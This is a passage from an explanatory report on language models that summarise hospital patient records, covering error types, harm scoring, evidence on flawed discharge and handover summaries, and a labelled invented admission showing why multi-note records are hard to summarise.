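# Summarising patient records with language models: the task, the errors and the safety requirements

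## Patient records and the summaries made from them

Clinical summarisation means shortening a patient's record for the next person who treats that patient. Doctors and nurses have long done this by hand. Since 2023, hospitals have also tried large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which can turn a stack of notes into a page of readable prose in seconds. Usually the model drafts the summary and a clinician checks it before anyone relies on it.

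The main appeal of using language models to summarise patient records is saving time. A single discharge summary takes a doctor 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2026), and *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (2025) reports that clinic staff spend close to 80 minutes a day reading charts before appointments. Errors in a summary are dangerous because the next clinician often has little else to go on. If the summary omits a blood thinner or includes a diagnosis the patient never had, the clinician may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

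### What the record holds

The US federal rule on hospital records, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires hospitals to keep orders, nursing notes, medication records, laboratory and radiology reports, vital signs and a discharge summary. After a stay of a few days, a typical electronic record contains at least the following.

| Document | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Admission note ("history and physical" in the US, "clerking" in the UK) | The doctor who admits the patient | The ward team, which needs the reason for admission, past illnesses, medicines, examination findings and first plan |
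| Progress note | A ward doctor, usually every day | The same team tomorrow, and whoever covers the night |
| Consultation note | A specialist from another department | The team that wanted the opinion |
| Nursing entries | Nurses, on every shift | The next nurse, and the doctors |
| Results | Laboratory staff and radiologists | The clinician who ordered the test |
| Orders | Doctors and other prescribers | The nurses, pharmacists and technicians who carry them out |
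| Old letters and summaries | Clinics, family doctors and other hospitals | Whoever was treating the patient at the time |

About 80% of a patient record is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026). The rest is in structured fields, such as a potassium value or a date of birth. Doctors write progress notes to record what has changed since the previous day, not for use in a discharge summary. They often start from a copy of the previous day's note, which is one cause of note bloat, the growth of records through copied, templated or repeated text.

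A summarising tool rarely receives the whole patient record. Carenzo and colleagues, working with a group of five London hospitals, left out some nursing notes and similar entries because the doctors on the team found them less useful for a discharge summary. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at a Dutch academic hospital. It received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only where a clinician had mentioned them in a note. Such selection can remove a fact before the model reads anything, and reviewers who compare the summary with the selected notes alone have little chance of noticing.

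The record itself also has gaps. For three of the nine test cases in London, the reviewing doctors said they would have to ask the treating team because the notes did not contain enough information. Carenzo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ando and colleagues, who traced 39% of the information in discharge summaries to sources outside the record, including the doctor's memory.

### Discharge summaries, handover notes and chart summaries

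When a patient leaves hospital, a ward doctor writes a discharge summary for the clinicians who take over, usually a family doctor or the physician at a nursing facility. Patients read it too. It normally covers diagnoses, medicines, allergies, results and plans for follow-up. Its narrative section, the hospital course, describes what happened during the stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) expected a complete hospital course to give the patient's initial presentation, the treatment and the resolution at discharge. At their hospital, New York University Langone, clinicians can write and update the hospital course during the stay, and the text then goes into the discharge template.

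A single doctor often has to compile the discharge summary for a stay that many people handled. Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* that, after a change of team, the last doctor must reconstruct events that happened while someone else was in charge. The family doctor then acts on the summary by continuing or stopping a medicine, chasing a test that was still pending, or arranging a scan.

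Clinicians write a handover note, called a handoff note in American hospitals, when they pass responsibility for a patient to another team or shift. The version that researchers have studied most closely goes from the emergency department to the inpatient ward. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe that transfer as poorly standardised and frequently verbal. Their hospital in New York introduced a mandatory written template in April 2023, which the emergency team fills in at admission with the history, the possible diagnoses, events in the department and the immediate plan. The ward team may act on the note within the hour, when the patient is present and the emergency doctor is still in the building, so some mistakes are easier to catch than in a letter that arrives at a family practice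 a week later.

A chart summary gives a clinician who is about to see a patient, in a clinic or an emergency department, the relevant history without having to open thirty old notes. Nobody used to write these summaries routinely; clinicians skimmed the record and remembered what they found. At the University of California, San Diego, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool in which the doctor picks notes from a list and the model condenses them. The doctor then sees the patient and decides what to ask, test and prescribe. Usually no second person checks the summary, because the person who requested it is also the person who uses it.

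### How a language model makes a summary

A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. To make a summary, the hospital's software combines the source notes with a written instruction, called the prompt, and gives both to the model. The model then produces the summary piece by piece, and each piece depends on the notes, the prompt and the words already produced. The basic procedure does not look up facts or check finished sentences against the notes unless developers add a step to do so.

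Prompts help only to a limited extent. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to add no information that was absent from the note, but it sometimes did so anyway. They also set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses each next piece of text, to zero. This makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

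Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. An ordinary English word averages about one and a third tokens, and drug names often break into several. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. The smaller of the two models in the emergency study had a window of 4,096 tokens, so the researchers excluded every note of 3,500 tokens or more. The San Diego tool had 8,192 tokens for input and output together, and one doctor complained that this left room for only two notes. Context windows have since grown much larger. Kahl and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 has a window of 400,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout has one of 10 million.

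These limits affected which stays researchers studied and how they prepared the notes. Williams and colleagues' study of discharge summaries at UCSF excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes and considered only stays of three to six days. Its results therefore cover fairly short admissions and leave out the long, complicated ones, where a doctor would most like help. The London team kept its long cases, and when the notes exceeded a window of 128,000 tokens, it split them into five overlapping chunks and had the model remove repeated passages first, a step that can itself go wrong. Newer models remove most of the need for such workarounds, but a model that can fit a whole record in its window may still choose poorly what to include in the summary.

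Extractive summarisation copies existing sentences from the notes, while abstractive summarisation paraphrases them in new sentences. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Of these, 17 used abstractive methods, 7 used extractive ones and a few combined the two. An extractive summary cannot contain an invented sentence, but it can leave out an important one, or copy "no sign of bleeding" from Monday's note when the patient bled on Tuesday. When a model writes an abstractive summary, it can combine facts from five notes into one readable sentence and misstate how they are related.

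Real systems combine the methods. Hartman and colleagues used fixed rules to carry over laboratory values, vital signs and medicines. A small model then selected the sentences most likely to belong in a handover note, and a second model wrote the narrative from that selection. The small model estimated salience, which is how important it is to include a piece of information in a given summary.

### Omission, hallucination and inaccuracy

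In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. Her source notes show that she takes the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. They also show that a radiologist saw a small lung nodule on her chest scan and advised a repeat scan in three months.

An omission is clinically important information that is in the source notes but missing from the summary. For example, a discharge summary might cover a patient's pneumonia well but leave out a nodule recorded in her notes.

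A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source notes don't support. For example, a summary might include an appointment with a cardiologist in two weeks that nobody arranged or discussed.

An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts or distorts the source notes, such as listing apixaban as once a day when it is twice a day in the notes. Some researchers count hallucinations and inaccuracies together, and "unsupported claim" is a convenient name for both.

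The boundary between inaccuracies and hallucinations is less firm than the examples suggest. At UCSF, Williams and colleagues counted an error in their emergency summaries as a hallucination only if the correct value was absent from the original note. In San Diego, a doctor reported that a cardiology note had "severe" narrowing of the aortic valve but the summary had "moderate". Kahl and colleagues classified this as a hallucination, but under the UCSF rule it is an inaccuracy because the correct word was in the note. Small and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only whether a hospital course was "confabulation-free", a standard that covers both hallucinations and erroneous entries.

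The choice of comparison text matters even more. Most of these researchers compared the summary with the source notes. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of discharge instructions, instead defined both omission and hallucination against a reference text. If a model correctly reports the lung nodule but the reference text doesn't mention it, this method can count a true and useful statement as a hallucination. It also misses the omission when neither text mentions the nodule.

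To identify an omission, a reviewer has to decide that the missing item belonged in the summary, a judgement that most other errors do not require. Williams and colleagues note that hospital doctors and family doctors disagree about how much a discharge narrative should contain. Readers may therefore differ on whether the same draft is complete.

Even when studies define errors the same way, they may count them differently. The UCSF emergency study reported the share of summaries with at least one error of each kind, while the UCSF discharge study reported the average number of errors per summary. In San Diego, Kahl and colleagues counted comments that doctors chose to type in, so the count leaves out any error that no doctor noticed or reported. Longer summaries also have more room for unsupported claims. Bednarczyk's later review of 32 studies, *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical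 Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), found that only half analysed failures, with definitions and methods that varied widely. A 10% rate in one paper and a 40% rate in another may therefore reflect different models, patients or counting methods. It is safer to compare a model with the doctors in the same study than with a model in a different one.

### How reviewers score harm

Counting errors gives a misspelt ward name the same weight as a missing allergy, so many researchers also score how much harm each error could do. They most often borrow a scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency that collects reports of safety incidents. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) lists the original scale's categories as no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm, death and unknown. Staff choose a category after an incident,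 based on the harm that remains after efforts to limit it. On a reporting form from the Oregon Patient Safety Commission, mild harm includes injury that leads only to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay, and severe harm means injury that interferes significantly with a person's abilities or quality of life.

Test summaries never reach a patient, so there is no actual harm to rate. Both UCSF studies therefore adapted the scale to rate potential harm and numbered its levels. In the emergency study, 0 means no potential for harm, 1 means emotional distress or inconvenience, 2 means additional treatment and 3 means temporary harm. Level 4 is permanent harm, levels 5 and 6 are more severe permanent harm, and 7 is death. Levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so a one-point difference between them may not mean much.

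Any such score depends on the reviewer's judgement of what the next clinician would do with the error, and for the emergency summaries a single senior doctor made all of these judgements. Averaging the scores also hides the most serious errors. If nine errors score 0 and one scores 7, the average is 0.7, which is below the level for mild and passing anxiety.

The New York handover study's safety scale runs in the opposite direction to UCSF's, from 1 for a life-threatening risk to 5 for no identified risk. Hartman and colleagues adapted it from a World Health Organization classification. They deliberately assumed the worst case by having reviewers rate safety as if the model's note replaced the doctor's without any editing. The Dutch researchers also used five-point scales with 5 as the best mark, but for completeness, correctness and conciseness. A good mark for correctness does not establish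 whether a summary could cause harm.

### How widely hospitals use these tools

Much of the spread has come through companies that sell record software. Epic Systems, one of the largest, offered its customers a hospital-course tool for testing in December 2023, according to Small and colleagues. By January 2026, Kahl and colleagues described Epic's chart-summary tool as available at a national scale in the United States. In April 2026, Mehri and colleagues reported that the discharge tool they had tested was open for routine use in their hospital, where clinicians must review and edit each draft. Some hospitals build their own tools. Stanford researchers introduced theirs on one unit in August 2025, and Healthcare Purchasing News reports that the unit's 11 physicians received drafts by secure email every morning.

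By late 2026, a hospital can get such a tool as a feature of software it already runs. It is much less clear how many clinicians use one on a given day, because these accounts show that the tools are available but give no figures for how many summaries doctors sign.

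## How errors in discharge and handover summaries harm patients

Doctors were writing flawed discharge summaries long before hospitals had language models, and those summaries are the baseline for judging any model. Researchers have measured how often they arrive late, lack information or list the wrong medicines, but have found it much harder to measure how often these flaws harm patients.

### Late and incomplete discharge summaries

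The broadest figures are old and come from *Deficits in communication and information transfer between hospital-based and primary care physicians* (Kripalani, LeFevre and colleagues, 2007), a review of 55 observational studies of what hospitals send to family doctors. The family doctor had the summary at the patient's first visit after discharge in only 12% to 34% of cases, and four weeks after discharge in only 51% to 77%. Hospital doctors and family doctors spoke directly in 3% to 20% of cases. The summaries that did arrive often lacked something the family doctor needed.

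| Information | Share of discharge summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Counselling given to the patient or family | 90–92% |
| Tests still pending at discharge | 65% |
| Diagnostic test results | 33–63% |
| Follow-up plans | 2–43% |
| Discharge medicines | 2–40% |
| Treatment or hospital course | 7–22% |

The review covers studies up to November 2006, when researchers were still testing computer-generated summaries as one of several remedies. Delivery has probably become faster since then, but sending a summary sooner does not make it more complete.

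Kripalani and colleagues also report that these gaps affected the quality of care in about a quarter of follow-up visits. That figure seems to rest on doctors' estimates. *The wrong stuff*, a Today's Hospitalist article about the review, describes a study in which family doctors estimated that missing information hurt their follow-up care about 24% of the time. The article also mentions a study with a trend towards more readmissions when the follow-up visit took place before the summary arrived.

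Some test results are still pending when a patient leaves hospital, meaning that the test has been sent off but the answer has not come back. Roy and colleagues followed 2,644 patients from two academic hospitals in 2004 (*Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, 2005). After discharge, 2,033 results came back for 1,095 of these patients (41%). A reviewing doctor judged 191 of the results potentially actionable, meaning that someone might need to act on them. The researchers asked the patients' doctors about 155 of the 191 and got 105 replies. The doctors had not known about 65 of those 105 results, and they agreed that 8 of the 65 needed urgent action. The researchers could not determine whether this harmed any patients.

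Discharge summaries should tell the next doctor about pending test results, but they often don't. Cunningham, Rice and Vasilevskis describe a 2009 study of 668 discharge summaries for patients with laboratory results pending. Only 168 of the summaries mentioned any pending test, and a third did not name an outpatient doctor or clinic to receive the results. The study did not check whether anyone followed the results up. For microbiology cultures, there is a rough estimate of how many important results are missed. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis in which 11% of positive cultures became final after discharge, and 4.2% of those were clinically important and still unaddressed. That is roughly one in 200 of all positive cultures.

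Newer work suggests that responsibility for following up pending test results is still unsettled. Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, surveyed 25 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating inpatients) and 25 residents (doctors in specialist training) at a children's hospital in Virginia. Only three hospitalists and two residents thought it was always or often clear who should follow up a pending result. Eleven hospitalists recalled missing a result in the past year, and another eleven were unsure whether they had. Two of the eleven who recalled a missed result agreed that it had delayed care, though a hospital doctor may never hear what happened to a child after discharge.

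### Medication discrepancies

A medication discrepancy is an unexplained difference between two lists of the same patient's medicines, such as the list from before admission and the one in the discharge summary. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients*, a Swedish study from 2019, cites research from Australia, the United States and Canada that found medication errors in roughly 10% to 40% of discharge documents. The most common discrepancy is a drug missing from the list. The Swedish study also found more discrepancies among patients taking more drugs, whose lists are harder to check by eye.

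Many of these errors enter the record at admission. *REAMINAS*, a 2026 study of medication lists taken in an emergency department, found that a significant number of discrepancies from admission were still present in the discharge letter, some of them involving high-risk drugs. It cites work on geriatric wards in which up to 41% of admission discrepancies reappeared in the letter. If a model accurately copies a wrong admission list into its summary, a reviewer who checks the summary against the source notes will not find the error.

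Alqenae, Steinke and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the nature and contributory factors of medication safety incidents*, cite a review of 54 studies in which about half of adult and elderly patients experienced a medication error after discharge and about one in five had an adverse drug event, which is an injury related to a drug. An error in the summary is only one possible cause, since a pharmacy can dispense the wrong strength and a correct drug at a correct dose can still injure someone.

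### Measured harm and potential harm

*Impact of electronic medication reconciliation interventions on medication discrepancies at hospital transitions*, a 2016 review, found that in most of the studies that assessed severity, most unintended medication discrepancies reached the patient without causing harm. Two studies reported actual harm, serious enough to need treatment or a longer stay, in 7% to 55% of discrepancies. This range is too wide to be much use for predicting how much harm a given error rate will cause.

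*Safety concerns should not end with discharge* describes a study of 400 patients who went home from a Canadian teaching hospital. The researchers reviewed records and telephoned patients about three weeks later. Two specialists then judged that medical care, rather than the illness, had injured 76 of the patients (19%). This count includes injuries from any part of their care, so it is only an upper limit on how many injuries bad summaries could have contributed to, and the actual number is unknown.

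The model studies score only the potential harm from the discharge summaries and emergency handover notes that doctors wrote and from the models' drafts. These scores are predictions that nobody can check against what happened to a patient.

Alqenae and colleagues analysed 1,121 reports of medication incidents after hospital discharge, filed in England and Wales between 2015 and 2019. Staff could enter either the actual or the potential severity of an incident, so the researchers recoded the severity by hand wherever the written account gave explicit evidence of what had happened. They found actual harm in 142 cases (12.6%), of which 58 were low, 69 moderate, 8 severe and 7 fatal. Another 871 reports (77.6%) contained too little information to tell whether harm had occurred.

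At least 12.6% of these reports therefore involved harm. Among the 250 reports with a clear outcome, the figure was 57%, but the share across all the reports is probably lower, because staff have more reason to record an outcome when it is bad. Neither percentage is a rate of harm per discharge, because incident reports include only what somebody noticed and chose to file.

### The I-PASS handover programme

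The best evidence that better handovers prevent injuries comes from I-PASS, a programme for residents handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong and what to do then), and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested it on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

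The hospitals combined changes to the handover form with training and a publicity campaign. They added the I-PASS headings to their written handover documents, and seven hospitals did this within the electronic record. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and had a computer module to study on their own. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. The hospitals promoted the programme with a logo and posters.

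Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, then collected data for another six at the same time of year as the first. The hospitals started in three staggered waves between 2011 and 2013. Research nurses searched records, orders and incident reports for possible errors five days a week, and gathered reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. A medical error was a preventable failure in care, whether or not it hurt anyone, and a preventable adverse event was an injury caused by such an error. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

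| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, or about one fewer adverse event for every 70 admissions. Residents spent about the same time on handover, 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 after.

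The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so another change over the same months could explain part of the fall. The nurses who looked for errors also knew which period they were in. However, injuries that no one could have prevented barely changed, as one would expect if the programme worked and the nurses had not simply become less thorough. Written and spoken handovers improved at every hospital.

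Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, did not fall significantly. Around 40% of the overall drop came from a mixed category of "other and multifactorial" errors, so it is hard to say exactly what the programme prevented. The hospitals also introduced every part of the programme at once, so the results don't separate the effect of the written document, the only part a model supplies when it drafts a handover note, from the effects of the training and the conversation.

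Later studies have not removed these doubts. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general medical wards. Harm from poor handovers fell by 47%, and major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year. These counts came from monthly surveys of residents, who knew about the programme. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no stake in it analysed the data.

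Independent results are weaker. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that handovers were better in eight of nine respects 18 months later, but readmissions had not changed significantly. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, which reviewed studies up to mid-2024, found two randomised trials of I-PASS, neither of which showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes. Many of those outcomes, such as length of stay, might not change even if handovers improved. AHRQ's reviewers rated the certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and injuries as moderate, which seems fair. Their review covers handovers between doctors on the same ward, not transfers from an emergency department to a ward.

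### How five errors reach a patient

The invented 74-year-old with pneumonia, who takes the blood thinner apixaban, can illustrate four of these errors. The pending result is a real case.

**A stopped drug listed as current.** A patient taking apixaban, a blood thinner, vomits blood on her third day in hospital, and the ward stops the drug. The discharge summary describes the bleed, but its medicine list comes from the admission note and still includes apixaban. Her family doctor's practice updates its records from the summary and renews the prescription, and she bleeds again at home. The ward doctor or a hospital pharmacist could have caught the mistake before she left by comparing the list with that day's drug chart. In the following days, her local pharmacist might have noticed that the hospital's prescription and the summary disagreed, and the patient might have objected if someone had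 told her to stop taking apixaban. The family doctor might also have noticed the error, because the summary showed a major bleed and a blood thinner on the same page.

A summary that omits an allergy can lead another doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. For example, a patient's daughter tells the admitting doctor that penicillin once made her mother's throat swell, but the summary leaves this out. Two months later, a doctor who has never met the patient treats her chest infection with amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. That doctor or the dispensing pharmacist could catch the omission by asking about allergies. Prescribing software will give a warning only if someone has entered the allergy in that system. The patient may not recognise the danger, because the name on the box doesn't contain the word "penicillin". If nobody catches the error before she takes the first dose, the next sign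 of it will be the allergic reaction. Such incidents seem to be rare in reports. Alqenae and colleagues found six incidents among 1,121 in which the patient was allergic to the treatment, but that category does not show whether a summary was at fault.

Krishnasamy and colleagues describe a child who complained of pain on passing urine the night before a planned discharge. A resident ordered a urine culture, but because of a miscommunication, the discharging team did not know a result was pending. The culture grew *E. coli*, and nobody acted on the result. Several days later the child came back with urosepsis, a urinary infection that triggers a dangerous reaction throughout the body, and needed intensive care before recovering fully.

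The night doctor could have mentioned the culture at the morning handover, and the day team could have checked for outstanding tests before discharge. After that, whoever received the result had the best chance of catching the omission, because a family doctor cannot follow up a test that nobody has mentioned. But staff at that hospital took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as dealt with. A summarising tool with access to orders could have listed the culture, while one given only the day team's notes would probably have missed it too.

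**A summary can record a tentative diagnosis as settled.** For example, a 74-year-old woman has swollen ankles. A ward doctor writes "possible heart failure" and suggests a heart scan after discharge, but the summary lists "heart failure" among her diagnoses, so her family doctor sees no reason to hurry the scan. When she becomes breathless a month later, the family doctor raises the dose of her water tablets instead of looking for a blood clot in the lung. Until the summary went out, the ward doctor was the person most likely to spot the change. A cardiologist or family doctor can still ask which test confirmed the diagnosis, but that becomes less likely as later letters repeat it. Counts of missing items and wrong drugs do not include this error, so it is hard to say how often doctors make it.

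A summary can misstate how severe a patient's condition is. The San Diego summary, for example, turned a "severe" valve narrowing into a "moderate" one. In a clinic, a doctor could correct this by opening the original cardiology note, but on a ward at night there is less time. The day doctor thinks the woman may get worse within hours, but the handover note calls her stable, so the night doctor sees her last. The night doctor could catch the error during the handover by repeating the assessment back and asking whether it is right. The nurse could catch it at the next check of the woman's breathing and oxygen level, but by then she may already be deteriorating. Often the note doesn't state severity at all. In *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020) found a statement of illness severity in 13% of handovers at one American paediatric residency programme that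 already used I-PASS. Retraining the residents did not change the figure.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than false statements because they give the reader nothing to check. If a summary wrongly lists apixaban, the patient can say that the hospital stopped it, the pharmacist can compare prescriptions, and the doctor can question why someone with a recent bleed is taking it. But when a summary leaves out a pending culture, the reader cannot tell from it that a result is still due.

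To find information missing from a summary, the reader has to suspect the omission and then search the source notes. The discharging doctor can do that, but the family doctor often can't because, as Krishnasamy and colleagues point out, the practice may use a different record system from the hospital. Family doctors are also short of time. Those interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* (2023) wanted a brief list of actions at the top, including pending results, and one explained that a visit "can get pretty chaotic fast". Such a list helps a busy doctor, but it also makes a missing item easier to overlook, since a doctor who has dealt with everything on the list has little reason to look for more.

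A single item missing from a list that otherwise looks complete is more dangerous than a missing list. If the whole medicine list is missing, any doctor will notice and can telephone the ward. One partial remedy is to make the writer state when there is nothing to report. In the I-PASS study, a handover document earned credit for its to-do list if it either listed tasks or stated that there were none. "No results pending" can still be wrong, but someone can check it against the laboratory system, whereas a blank space may mean only that nobody looked.

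## Why a record of many notes is harder to summarise than one document

A single document usually has one author, who finished it at one time and could remove any contradictions. A hospital record has many authors, who write for different colleagues over several days and rarely go back to correct an earlier entry. A model that summarises the record has to work out which statements are still true as well as which are important.

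### A six-day admission

In this invented example, an 81-year-old man comes into hospital with pneumonia on Monday 2 March and goes home on Saturday 7 March. He has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and takes the blood thinner apixaban to prevent them. His notes mention blood tests for creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work badly, and troponin, which rises when the heart muscle is damaged.

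| Date | Note | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Admission note | Pneumonia, start antibiotics. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. Troponin slightly raised, possible heart attack. Creatinine 1.7, was 1.1 in January. Says he takes no anti-inflammatory painkillers. |
| 3 March | Progress note | Pneumonia, on antibiotics. Black stool overnight, hold apixaban. Possible heart attack, cardiology to see. |
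| 4 March | Cardiology consultation | Repeat troponins steady, heart scan normal. This was not a heart attack. |
| 4 March | Endoscopy report | Small stomach ulcer, not bleeding. Can restart apixaban in 48 hours. |
| 4 March | Pharmacist's note | Daughter says he takes ibuprofen most days for his knee. |
| 5 March | Progress note | Pneumonia improving. Apixaban on hold. Possible heart attack, cardiology to see. |
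| 5 March, 23:40 | Night doctor's note | Temperature 38.4 °C. Blood cultures sent. |
| 6 March | Pharmacist's note | Apixaban restarted at 2.5 mg twice a day: over 80, creatinine still 1.7. |
| 7 March | Interim laboratory report | Blood cultures from 5 March: no growth at 36 hours. Final report to follow. |
| 7 March | Progress note | Feels well, no fever, home today. Apixaban on hold. Possible heart attack, cardiology to see. |

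The ward doctor wrote the progress notes of 5 and 7 March by copying the one from 3 March and changing the beginning, so the last note of the stay contains two statements that were already out of date. A correct draft of the discharge summary to the man's family doctor might read as follows.

> **Hospital course.** He had pneumonia, which improved with antibiotics. After a black stool on 3 March the ward stopped his apixaban, and endoscopy the next day showed a small stomach ulcer that was not bleeding. The ward restarted apixaban on 6 March at 2.5 mg twice a day, half his previous dose, because he is over 80 and his creatinine is still 1.7 (1.1 in January). Cardiology ruled out a heart attack on 4 March. He told the admitting doctor that he takes no anti-inflammatory painkillers, but his daughter says he takes ibuprofen most days. Blood cultures from 5 March, sent because of a fever, show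 no growth at 36 hours, and the final result is pending. The ward doctor has four points to settle before sending this summary: who will follow up the cultures, when someone should repeat his creatinine, the lack of any mention in the notes of a medicine to protect his stomach, and the progress note of 7 March, which still lists apixaban as on hold.

The summary has to give the full history of the apixaban because the family doctor still has a prescription for 5 mg on file. "Apixaban restarted" would be true, but the practice might then renew the old dose. The reason for the change matters too. Doctors halve the dose in atrial fibrillation when a patient meets two of three conditions: age 80 or over, low body weight and raised creatinine. If this man's kidneys recover, he will meet only one, and the lower dose may no longer protect him well enough against a stroke.

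The summary could leave out the suspected heart attack or report that cardiology ruled it out, but it must not list the heart attack as a diagnosis. A family doctor who read that the patient had just had a heart attack might prescribe aspirin, which is risky for someone with a stomach ulcer who also takes a blood thinner.

The record doesn't establish whether the patient takes ibuprofen, which can cause both ulcers and kidney damage. Choosing either version would be a guess, so the summary gives both and names who said what. The draft also leaves the follow-up questions open. A model could easily write "repeat creatinine in two weeks". That would be sensible advice, but it would be a hallucination under the definitions used here because nobody at the hospital has decided it.

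### Volume and repetition

Real admissions of this length produce far more text. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the task of generating a hospital course from all the notes of a stay, using 109,726 admissions to Columbia University's hospital in New York between 2010 and 2014. The average stay lasted 5.8 days and produced about 19 notes totalling 1,061 sentences, which the doctor condensed into a hospital course of about 18 sentences. These counts cover only admission, progress and consultation notes, so the complete records were longer.

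Some stays produce many more notes. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used records from a Chicago hospital that averaged about 55 notes per admission. The largest admission in MIMIC-III, a widely used public database of intensive care records, has 1,233 notes.

A summariser can't rely on only the latest notes. Adams and colleagues identified the medical terms that appeared in both the notes and the doctor's hospital course, then measured how many notes someone would have to read to find them all. A reader starting from the first day would need 80% of the notes on average, and a reader working backwards from the last day would need 73%. In the example, the final progress note omits the ulcer, the new dose and the cultures.

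Much of this text is repetition. At Columbia, 23% of the sentences were exact copies of earlier ones, and many others were copies with small changes. Adams and colleagues cite a study which found that doctors typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%, while the other 36% came in automatically from other parts of the record.

Repetition also misleads in patient records, whereas in a news report or a scientific paper a repeated point is usually important. A long-established method called LexRank relies on repetition by selecting the sentences that most resemble the others. On the Columbia notes it hardly did better than choosing sentences at random, scoring 0.18 against 0.17 for overlap with the words of the doctor's summary. However, the more often the notes mentioned a condition or drug, the more likely the doctor was to include it. Frequency is therefore some guide to the subjects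 a summary should cover, but a poor guide to which sentence about them is right. In the example, "possible heart attack" appears four times and the cardiologist's correction once.

### Choosing what matters for the reader

Most sentences in a record do not belong in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 internal medicine admissions of more than 24 hours at a large academic hospital. They removed templated text from the notes, which left 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission, and compared each sentence with the hospital course that the doctor had written.

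| How the doctor's hospital course reflected the sentence | Share of sentences | Per average admission |
|---|---|---|
| Directly: it states the same fact | 5.9% | about 34 |
| Indirectly: the sentence supports a statement in it but adds a detail, such as a value or a time | 30.5% | about 177 |
| Not at all | 63.5% | about 368 |

GPT-5-mini assigned these labels, and it was not especially reliable. On a sample of 300 sentences, it agreed with each of two clinicians about 70% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other 81% of the time. Most of their disagreements were between "indirectly" and "not at all", so the 5.9% figure is probably more reliable than the split between the other two groups.

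Lin and colleagues collected the data to train a program that detects omissions, and they also tested whether simple features of a sentence could predict whether it would be included in a summary. They used a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often a sentence recurred scored 0.506 and its position in the record scored 0.537, both close to chance. The words in the sentence scored 0.767, and GPT-5-mini, given the sentence and some of the surrounding record, scored 0.806. A summariser has to understand the content to choose well, and even then its choices differ from the doctor's.

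These data show what doctors included, which is not always what they should have included. Adams and colleagues call doctors' summaries "silver-standard" for this reason, and the gaps that Kripalani and colleagues found in discharge summaries support this view. A model trained on past summaries may learn to leave out pending tests because doctors often did.

What belongs in a summary also depends on who will read it, even when the notes are the same. The night doctor who takes over on 5 March needs to know that the man passed a black stool two days ago, that his apixaban is on hold and what to do if his blood pressure drops. His January creatinine result is not urgent for the night doctor, but the family doctor needs it and has no use for his blood pressure that night. The OmitEHR figures cover only hospital courses in discharge summaries, so the proportions for a handover note could be quite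 different.

### The order of events and the current state

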